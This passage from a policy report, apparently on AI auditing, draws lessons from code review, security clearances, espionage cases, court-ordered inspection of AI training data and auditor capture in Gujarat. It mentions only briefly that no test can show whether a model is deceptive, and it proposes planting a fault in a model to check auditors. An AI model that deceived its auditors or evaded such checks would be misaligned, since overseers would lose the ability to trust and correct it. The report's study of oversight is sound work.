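Huawei's reviewers could at least aim to get through every relevant product in two years. Reviewing TikTok, the video app developed by the Chinese company ByteDance, was a bigger task. To calm American fears of Chinese control, ByteDance proposed that Oracle, a US software company, inspect the app's source code. In 2024, while defending a law to force TikTok's sale, the US government argued in court that this would not be enough. It estimated that the code had about two billion lines and would take three years to review.

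Blaze and colleagues assumed a review rate of 100 lines an hour for voting machines. At that rate, two billion lines would take 20 million hours, or about 10,000 people working for a year. Finishing in three years would take more than 3,000 full-time reviewers, so the government's figure only makes sense if software did most of the reviewing. ByteDance would also have changed much of the code by then.

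Once reviewers trust one version of a product, they can examine only the changes in later versions, as long as each update is small. Huawei's updates were often too large for this, because a single patch could alter a large part of a product. AI models are even harder to review this way, because further training can shift a great many weights slightly, and no auditor can read the differences line by line to see which behaviour has changed. After a substantial update, the auditor would have to run most of the tests again.

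## Security clearances: vetting the people who see secrets

Huawei's reviewers at Banbury worked under escort until the British government had finished checking their backgrounds. The United States vets people on a far larger scale. Millions of American government employees and contractors hold a security clearance, which is an official decision to trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. Much of what they can read is stored on networks that thousands of others can access.

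### From sponsor to secure room

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency or a contractor has to sponsor them for work that requires classified information, so an independent critic with no government work has no way to start. At a contractor, the company's security officer starts the application. The government may reject a request that lacks a contract number, according to *Processing an Applicant for an Industrial Personnel Security Clearance*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that DCSA carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations.

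The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and crimes. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for sensitive posts, interview people who know the applicant. For a Top Secret clearance, they also check the records of a spouse or live-in partner, according to DCSA's *FAQs*. An adjudicator then weighs the results against national guidelines. Adjudicators consider the whole person, so a bad debt or an old offence need not disqualify the applicant. An agency can also accept a clearance another agency has already granted, which officials call reciprocity.

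For decades, investigators repeated the check every few years. They are now replacing those repeats with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records for new problems. The Defense Department has enrolled 3.6 million people, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Employee Vetting Doctrine Advances Security Clearance Reform*. Clearance holders must also report changes in their lives that could affect their eligibility. Alerts are useful only if someone follows them up, and *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 contractors were pressing DCSA for figures on how it resolves them.

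Under the need-to-know rule, a person with the right clearance may read a document only if whoever holds it first decides that the person's job requires it. Officials also divide the most sensitive intelligence into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, and keep it in secure rooms where phones are forbidden.

Companies need their own clearance before they can hold classified work. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, says that after DCSA accepts a company's sponsorship, the company's key managers need personal clearances, DCSA makes its own assessment, and the company must address any foreign ownership, control or influence. The guide also says that nobody publishes an average time for the process. An AI evaluation group with foreign directors or large foreign donors could find the process slow.

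### How many people, and how long they wait

Just over 4 million people held clearances in the 2016 financial year, down from a peak of 5.1 million in 2013, according to POGO, a group that monitors the US government. The total is probably still in the millions, given the size of the Defense Department's vetting programme.

Waiting times have fallen sharply, according to quarterly government figures quoted in *What DCSA Actually Does*, from the same job board. An initial investigation for a high-risk post took 163 days on average between April and June 2025 and 57 in the first three months of 2026, against a goal of 45. The time for moderate-risk posts fell from 62 days to 44, still about three times the goal of 15. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials credit AI with speeding up parts of the work.

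The averages cover only the fastest 90 per cent of cases and leave out the adjudication that follows. They also include jobs that involve no classified information. The slowest tenth probably includes many applicants who have foreign relatives or have lived abroad for long periods, and such people are common in AI research.

GAO examined 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) used to oversee clearances in 2024, and found 63 per cent inaccurate or incomplete. Much of what officials told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated how long the process took. DCSA has since changed how it calculates its figures, so recent ones should be more reliable. About 250 prospective employees of the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) were waiting for clearance in September 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting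 clearance, agency chief says* (2026).

### Americans who spied

In 1985 investigators caught John Walker, a US Navy radioman who had been betraying secrets for about 20 years. The Defense Department responded by founding PERSEREC, a research centre that studies why trusted people break that trust. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 people in PERSEREC's database. Most spied for foreign governments, but others leaked to the press or broke export laws.

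| Share of offenders | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Worked for a government contractor | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Volunteered, rather than being recruited | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money was the main or only motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause was the main or only motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
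| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

The 62 people without clearances across the whole period are a problem for any system that relies on vetting. Twenty-one had an accomplice with access, and ten relied on their memory of secrets from an earlier job. A secure room cannot stop people from remembering what they saw there. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba with his wife, memorised information at work or took notes home for her to transcribe. An AI auditor could take a training method in the same way, although nobody could memorise a model's weights.

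Herbig finds the fall in long spying careers heartening. Some of the fall may not be real, because a person who began spying in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015.

Some spies were recruited with offers that looked like ordinary professional work. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman with a handler in China, paid a retired Air Force officer $800 to $1,500 apiece for "opinion papers", which prosecutors described as thinly disguised military reports. He cultivated a Pentagon weapons analyst by offering him a future partnership in a consulting firm. AI evaluators also write paid reports and move between employers, so a similar offer might not seem odd to them.

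Self-reporting failed in at least one case, much as it had with Liang, the FDA chemist who left his share trading off his annual forms. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii who had to disclose his foreign contacts, changed his Chinese girlfriend's name to a masculine one on the forms. He also gave her classified information.

### Two administrators who read too much

Edward Snowden maintained computers for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2012 and 2013 he copied more than 1.5 million classified documents and gave some of them to journalists. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) explains how he did it. The review is hostile to Snowden, and the committee interviewed neither him nor his immediate colleagues.

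None of Snowden's methods took advanced skill. He ran download tools that the NSA provided for administrators, used his privileges to search colleagues' network drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details. When a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was unusually full and asked why, he gave an explanation that fitted his job.

The vetting system had also missed a warning. In 2010 the CIA, a former employer, refused Snowden access because of an entry in a shared clearance database. The NSA had checked the database in 2009, apparently just before the entry appeared, and received no alert about it. But the larger failure was in controlling access, since an administrator can usually keep a server running without reading the files on it. The committee thought that three fairly simple measures could have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took: detecting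 bulk downloads, disabling removable drives for staff who did not need them, and requiring two people for each transfer. In August 2016 inspectors found that the NSA still had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

Snowden said he was exposing unlawful surveillance. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that one programme he had revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, went beyond what Congress had authorised. The committee found no evidence that he had first raised such concerns with oversight officials, and said the law would have protected him if he had. Whichever account is fairer, someone with a clearance who distrusts the official channel may go public instead. An AI auditor who finds something dangerous will need somewhere other than the developer to report it.

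Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, received his Top Secret clearance in 2021. He needed access to an intelligence network to maintain it. From about February 2022, he posted material from the network on Discord, a chat service. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

Teixeira's colleagues had seen enough to stop him much earlier. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents. He was reading intelligence reports in mid-2022, and in September a colleague saw him copying from them onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it. In October he answered questions at a briefing with details he had no reason to know. In January 2023 a colleague caught him reading the reports again, after he had twice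 been ordered to stop.

Three people in Jack Teixeira's unit deliberately failed to report all this to the proper security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. His background check had turned up some negative information, but investigators did not routinely pass such details to a person's unit.

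Need-to-know failed here because the rule assumes that one person asks for a document and another decides whether to hand it over, but on a network readers can open documents without asking anyone. Some of Teixeira's colleagues believed that anyone with the right clearance and a login could read whatever they found. The unit also encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. At night, members of a three-person crew could spend hours alone in the secure building, with no controls on what they printed.

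An evaluator with an account on an AI developer's servers would be in a similar position. Permission settings that allow access only to the model being tested, and only during the test, would be safer than telling the evaluator not to look at anything else.

### When the vetting itself fails

A private company, USIS, had carried out Snowden's routine recheck in 2011 for the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). A later official review found the recheck incomplete. According to the House Intelligence Committee, USIS did not try to verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. It also did not check his account of a past security violation, and the only character references it obtained came from his mother and his girlfriend.

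Blake Percival, a former USIS executive, sued the company over a wider problem, and the government joined his case (Justice Department, *US Government Intervenes in False Claims Lawsuit Against United States Investigations Services*). USIS allegedly told OPM that cases were complete when some of the reports had not received the quality review that the contract required, a practice known inside the company as "dumping" or "flushing" (Federal News Network). In 2015 USIS and its parent company settled by giving up claims to at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them (Justice Department). They admitted no guilt (Washington Technology, *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga*, 2015).

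If the allegation was true, the failure was in quality control. An unreviewed report can still be accurate, so this failure does not show that many unsuitable people got clearances. But an employer cannot tell from a clearance whether anyone reviewed the investigation behind it.

In 2015 the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that hackers had stolen its background-investigation records. The theft exposed 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million other people, mostly their spouses or partners, according to an announcement republished by the Air Force's 446th Airlift Wing. The files covered applicants' families, health, finances and criminal histories, and sometimes included notes from investigators' interviews, according to Grand Forks Air Force Base's *OPM acts to protect federal workers, others from cyber threats*. OPM later found more stolen fingerprint records in its archives,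 which raised the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million (OPM, 2015; CU Times, 2015).

This happened because the system failed to protect the files it had collected, and it didn't require anyone to misjudge an applicant. A foreign intelligence service could use those files to look for people with debts or relatives abroad. A body that vetted AI auditors would build up a smaller collection of the same kind. It could reduce the risk by keeping its decisions and destroying most of the evidence behind them, but investigators would then have less to compare at the next check.

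### Why the number of readers matters

Suppose each person with access leaks in a given year with probability p, independently of everyone else. The chance that none of n people leaks is then (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance of a leak within a year is about 0.4 per cent among 39 people, the number of staff at Banbury at the end of 2019. Among 2,000 people it is 18 per cent. Over ten years the chances rise to about 4 and 86 per cent respectively.

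Cutting the list from 2,000 people to 1,000 would reduce the yearly chance to 9.5 per cent. To do the same, better vetting would have to halve the risk from each of the 2,000. A shorter list is easier to verify, because anyone can count the names on it, while it would be very hard to prove that a vetting programme had halved the risk.

The true p could be very different. Of the 67 offenders who began after 1989, 37 held a clearance at the time, or about 1.4 a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives a total of 4,249,053 cleared people in 2015. These figures imply a rate of about one in three million a year, which would put the chance for 2,000 people below 0.1 per cent. That is almost certainly too low for AI, because the rate counts only the spies whom the authorities found and made public, and because few cleared workers handle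 anything a rival state would want as much as a frontier model's weights.

The assumption that people leak independently is also unrealistic. Spies recruit their friends and spouses, and Snowden used his colleagues' access. When leaks cluster like this, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same p, but each leak tends to do more damage. Poor supervision can also raise p for everyone in an office. The formula also doesn't distinguish the leak of a single test result from the theft of a whole model.

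Reducing the number of cleared people helps most when it removes those who could reach the secret. In the 2014 financial year the number of Americans with clearances fell by about 600,000, which the Federation of American Scientists attributes to a deliberate effort. The number with access to classified information fell by only 164,000. Most of the people who lost clearances seem not to have been using them, so the risk probably fell much less than the number of clearances did. Removing a few administrators with Snowden's privileges might have reduced the risk more.

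### What clearances cost a reviewer

With rare exceptions, only US citizens can hold an American clearance. A similar rule for AI audits would exclude many of the people best able to do them. The International Atomic Energy Agency manages to inspect nuclear sites with an international staff. Citizenship is also a crude test of loyalty. A 2008 PERSEREC study found that 65 per cent of American spies were born in the United States, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The other 35 per cent is well above naturalised citizens' share of the population, which supporters of the rule could cite in its favour. But the study covered only Americans, so it cannot show how foreign reviewers would behave.

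Clearance delays matter more for an audit than for a career, because an audit may last only weeks. California's reviewers had Sequoia's voting-machine code for six weeks, less time than the average high-risk background investigation took in early 2026. A standing pool of cleared auditors would avoid the wait, but developers and officials would keep meeting the same few reviewers, and any specialist an audit unexpectedly needed would still have to wait for clearance.

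Clearance can also limit what a reviewer publishes. American intelligence officers agree to submit their writing to the government before publication, even after they leave. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without permission, although the government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets. If auditors had to follow the same rule, the official who approves a report might be the one it criticises. A limit like California's, which lets reviewers speak after 45 days, would help here too.

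A sponsor can go further and end the reviewer's access. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and had later advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after his death, the Energy Department voided that decision because the process had been flawed. Critics who lose a clearance today have limited recourse in the courts. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a refusal. Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026) reports that recommendations GAO made in 2014 about revoking clearances were still open this October. A sponsor can also end a reviewer's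 access without revoking a clearance, by ending the contract that justified the access.

The drawbacks of clearances are easiest to accept for the few people who could copy a frontier model's weights. A foreign intelligence service might spend years cultivating one evaluator. A background check might find a debt or hidden relationship beforehand that the service could exploit, whereas a confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue only after a leak. Clearances can also improve some audits, since an evaluator testing whether a model reveals nuclear-weapons secrets has to know what those secrets are. The case for excluding foreigners and vetting reports before publication is much weaker for auditors who only send prompts to a model or compare a developer's safety policy with its records, because they can do far less harm.

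## Court-ordered inspection of source code and training data

American courts let outsiders read valuable secrets without giving them security clearances. Before trial, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant material from the other, including trade secrets, through a process called discovery. The reader may be a rival company's lawyer or paid expert. A protective order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it, and a judge can punish anyone who violates the order. Authors and newspapers suing AI developers have used discovery to inspect training data that the public has never seen.

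### How a protective order works

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* is a template that parties to a case can adapt. Its strictest general label is "attorneys' eyes only". An owner may use it only for extremely sensitive material whose disclosure would risk serious harm that no milder measure could prevent. The other side's outside lawyers can read this material, but its executives and engineers can't. The parties may also agree to give access to in-house lawyers who take no part in competitive decisions, but that access can't include source code.

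Lawyers usually need experts to make sense of code. Under the template, an expert can't be a past or current employee of a party or its competitors, or be about to join one. The lawyers must first send the owner the expert's CV, a list of everyone who has paid for the expert's professional work in the past five years, and a list of every case in which the expert has testified in that time. The owner then has 14 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, a judge decides, and the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need. An owner therefore can't exclude a well-informed critic just by objecting. In AI, the ban on past employees would rule out many of the best-qualified auditors.

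Experts read source code in a secured room, on a computer with no network connection. The owner may watch them only to check that nobody copies anything. The experts can request printouts of short extracts they need for court documents, but not printouts just to make the code easier to read. They must lock the printouts away and may not scan them.

An optional clause bars anyone who has seen the other side's most sensitive material from helping to draft patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. This limits how they can use what they remember. A similar rule could temporarily bar AI auditors from designing training methods for a competitor, although fewer people might then be willing to do audits.

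The template also discourages excessive secrecy, unlike the regulators' rules that let firms mark almost anything as confidential without penalty. It prohibits labelling documents in bulk. If the other side challenges a label and the two cannot agree, the owner must ask the court to uphold the label no later than 21 days after the challenge, or lose the protection.

Anyone who discloses protected material by mistake must immediately tell the owner in writing and try to retrieve it. Judges can make offenders pay costs, treat disputed facts as proved, or strike out their evidence. They keep the harshest penalties, such as dismissing a case, for bad faith or wilful misconduct.

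### Inspecting AI training data

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors accused OpenAI of training its models on their books without permission. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that the two sides agreed on how the authors' lawyers and experts could inspect the training datasets. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the agreement. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view its training data.

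Two other groups of plaintiffs negotiated similar terms. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2024) set the terms for The New York Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI. Authors suing Anthropic submitted their terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025).

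| Case | Material | Place | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI* | Training datasets | OpenAI's San Francisco office | A secured computer with no network connection |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | Training data | OpenAI's San Francisco office, or a secure site of its choice | Working days from 8.30 to 5, with five days' notice; automated searches could run overnight |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (proposed) | Training data and source code | Anthropic's San Francisco office, or a secure site of its choice | Working days from 9 to 5, with five working days' notice after the first visit |

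Neither the newspapers' rules nor the Anthropic rules limit the total number of inspection days. Both let the plaintiffs ask for their own software on the inspection computer, and both keep the developer's observers outside the room. The experts can write down file names but can't copy the data into their notes. In the newspapers' case, they can also write down statistics such as the number of matches.

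To take an extract away, the experts save it in a folder marked "Print Request". OpenAI then has seven working days to supply it or object, and Anthropic has five. This shows the developer which passages the experts found most useful. That matters more in a safety audit, where the developer could work out what the auditor was testing for, than in a lawsuit, where the plaintiffs will eventually have to show their evidence.

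Neither set of rules mentions running a model or examining its weights. The experts could find out whether a developer had collected a particular book, but not what the model had learned from it. These cases are a useful precedent for showing auditors how a model was trained, but a much weaker one for white-box access.

In January 2025, the *Order on Discovery Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required OpenAI to let the authors inspect the training text for unfinished models that the public could not yet use, including one known as "Orion". The order covered a model only if it had completed pre-training, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text, and OpenAI intended to put it into production. OpenAI had offered these terms as a compromise. An AI regulator could use the same conditions to trigger an audit before release.

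### The erased searches

OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines (simulated computers running on a larger one) for searching its data. The newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024, according to *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit (updated)*. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased all the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*.

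OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the original folder structure. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, put the loss at a week's worth of search results, while *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*, in eWeek, reported that the plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI replied that it had been making a change to the machine at the newspapers' request.

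Whichever side was more at fault, the reviewers had kept their work on a machine that the company under review could wipe. An auditor working on a developer's servers should have a backup that the developer's engineers can't alter, even if the backup has to stay in the same building.

### When inspection is not enough

Some datasets are too large or awkward to examine in a locked room. The writers suing OpenAI in *Tremblay* wanted a full copy of "English Colang", a collection used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, which would have left out most short works. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025) describes how the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in late January 2025 to hand over the whole dataset. It had apparently been difficult to navigate under the inspection rules, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the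 World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025).

OpenAI had warned that this would put the data on a less secure system, so the judge told the parties to write a new security protocol and file it under seal. That may have protected the data, but nobody designing an AI audit can learn from the protocol.

The newspapers also wanted records of what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 Wang, the magistrate judge in their case, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs on 26 September. For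 more than four months, an order meant to preserve evidence had made OpenAI store more private conversations that could have been stolen.

That June, a draft order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, proposed that OpenAI anonymise a sample of 10 million rows of conversation data and search it by keyword itself. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised logs. She found that OpenAI had not explained how this would endanger its users' privacy when a protective order was in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

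OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to let it narrow the logs to relevant ones first. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), by 10 December Wang had ordered the company to give the same logs to the authors suing it and had refused to put the orders on hold. Sidney Stein, a more senior judge, upheld her decision in January 2026. He also rejected OpenAI's privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

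OpenAI had kept tens of billions of logs, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, so 20 million is at most about 0.1 per cent of them. A random sample, unlike a set chosen by keyword, can show how often something happens. If one conversation in a million reproduced a newspaper article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples. Safety auditors could learn a lot from similar samples, but the secrets in them belong partly to users, who take no part in the negotiations.

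### How Apple's licence terms reached Samsung

The filings in these AI cases record no leak from an inspection room, but most of them date from before the inspections finished. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2014) describes a better-documented failure in the patent case between the phone makers Apple and Samsung.

Samsung's damages expert, David Teece, wrote a report that discussed the terms of Apple's confidential patent licences with Nokia and Ericsson. Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, was supposed to black out those terms before showing the report to Samsung. In March 2012 a junior lawyer working late missed some of them. The firm put the report on a file-sharing site and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for downloading it. More than 200 unauthorised people eventually received it.

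The same junior lawyer spotted the mistake in December, after a colleague emailed the report to Samsung again. The colleague asked the recipient to delete that copy, but nobody told Apple or Nokia, or looked for the copies sent earlier. Two weeks later the firm sent Samsung a corrected report and an email chain that showed where to find the secrets in older versions. The corrected report still contained some of Ericsson's terms.

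The breach came to light only because of a meeting in June 2013. According to a Nokia executive, Seungho Ahn of Samsung recited the terms of Nokia's licence with Apple and said that "all information leaks". Ahn said he was quoting an estimate based on public information. Nokia went to court on 1 July. Quinn Emanuel confirmed the disclosure to Nokia on 16 July, but Samsung's side did not tell Apple's lawyers until 1 August.

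Samsung claimed that many of the relevant documents were confidential legal advice, so Judge Paul Grewal read more than 20,000 pages in private. He was not persuaded that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations with Nokia or Ericsson. He punished the distribution of the report to hundreds of people and the failure to tell Apple immediately, but not the first mistake, since such errors are bound to happen in a large case. He blamed the firm for having no second check on redactions, and Samsung for circulating legal documents so widely.

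Apple and Nokia had asked for much tougher penalties, including a ten-year ban on the firm's acting against Nokia. Grewal called most of their proposals "ludicrously overbroad". He ordered the firm to pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs and ensure that Samsung's copies were destroyed, and required each side to approve the other's redactions for the rest of the litigation. The final amounts, which he imposed on Samsung and the firm together, were $1,145,027.95 to Nokia and $893,825.77 to Apple, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Samsung's Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of Magistrate Judge* (2015). Those sums covered the cost of pursuing the breach, and he did not put a value on the information itself.

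The secret leaked through a report that someone wrote afterwards, so a locked room would not have prevented it. An AI auditor that compared several developers in one report would run the same risk each time it sent a draft to one of them. It would help to let each developer check the redactions of its own secrets before anyone else receives the draft, as long as developers could not use the check to remove criticism.

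The duty to report a breach also failed, because it relied on the people who had caused the breach. Apple might never have found out if Ahn had kept quiet. A record of who had opened each copy would have given investigators somewhere to start.

### Experts who work for one side

The opposing side chooses and pays the experts who inspect the secret, so they have little reason to go easy on its owner. But they depend on a client who wants to win, and that client's lawyers have no incentive to draw attention to a finding that helps their opponent. A reader who sees only one side's report should allow for that. The owner's lawyers can challenge exaggerated claims in court, a check that most audits lack.

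Courts can also compel a company to disclose material it would probably refuse to show an invited auditor. In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to turn over internal Slack messages and emails about training and its deletion of books from a pirate library, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). She rejected OpenAI's claim that most of the documents were legal advice.

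But a court can order only what the case needs. In *Tremblay*, the magistrate judge refused to order an extra search for documents about torrents, a method of sharing files, because he found the authors' suspicion of gaps speculative. Safety auditors often have to start from a suspicion and might find little if they had to justify each request this way.

The experts are also restricted in what they can say. Under the California template, they can use protected material only for the lawsuit, and they must keep it secret after the case ends unless the owner or a court releases them. An expert who noticed a dangerous flaw while looking for copied novels could not simply report it to a regulator. Some findings become public in court filings or at trial, but if the parties settle first, the public may never learn what the experts saw.

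Lawsuits are also slow. The authors and The New York Times both sued OpenAI in 2023, but neither agreed with OpenAI on rules for inspecting its training data until the autumn of 2024. If a safety audit took that long to begin, the model could easily be released first.

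## Who appoints and pays the reviewer

In a lawsuit, the side that wants to see confidential material chooses and pays the expert who reviews it. In many other reviews, the company that owns the material does this instead. Vendors paid the laboratories that tested their voting machines, and Huawei owned the centre that inspected its code. A company in that position can get a lenient report without bribing anyone.

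### How capture works without bribery

A company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. If the company also pays, a reviewer who writes a harsh report may not be hired again. Even an unpaid reviewer may need the company's permission to examine its next product. Individual reviewers may also hope to work for the company, since it may be the best-paying employer for people with their skills.

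Without any explicit agreement, a reviewer who wants repeat business can give the client the benefit of the doubt on every close call and sincerely believe the finished report. The market can also favour leniency even if no reviewer adjusts their judgement to please a client. If ten honest auditors differ in strictness and companies can choose among them, the strictest will tend to run short of work.

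Credit ratings provide some evidence for this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But the agencies may have differed in other ways too, and an experiment can better rule those out.

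### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution in three seasons and reported to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

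By 2009 the regulators, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for two years at 233 plants, chosen at random from the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The other 240 stayed in the old system.

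| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

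The back-checkers came from engineering colleges that did not compete for this work. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the back-checker's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings vary. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor and back-checker agreed, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned the top rate and the least accurate quarter earned the lowest.

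Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also re-measured plants in the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The engineers found 59 per cent of readings above the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a number under the limit instead of measuring.

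Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not eliminate them. For airborne particles, 39 per cent of auditors' readings in the new system still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had, so the improvement did not simply come from the new system attracting firms that were more honest. This is unusually good evidence that reviewers' terms of appointment can matter more than their character.

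About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The plants had reason to fear an accurate report, because the board had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. An honest audit of an AI developer may change much less if no regulator acts on it.

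More scrutiny alone did not have the same effect. In a separate part of the project, retired officials roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year per plant. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results showing that the board cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of punishment.

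In the audit experiment, the researchers could not measure what each change contributed, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the experiment. They introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and back-checks as one package, and added the bonus later. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one whoever pays, and an auditor whose work nobody checks can take money on the side. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

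Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in the match. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

This would be harder to do for AI. The Gujarat researchers could choose from dozens of audit firms with similar skills, and anyone with the right instrument could check a reading. No instrument can measure whether a model is deceptive, and a second team that repeats an audit may miss the same things as the first. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could do this by occasionally giving auditors a model with a planted fault.

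### Inspectors who went to work for KPMG

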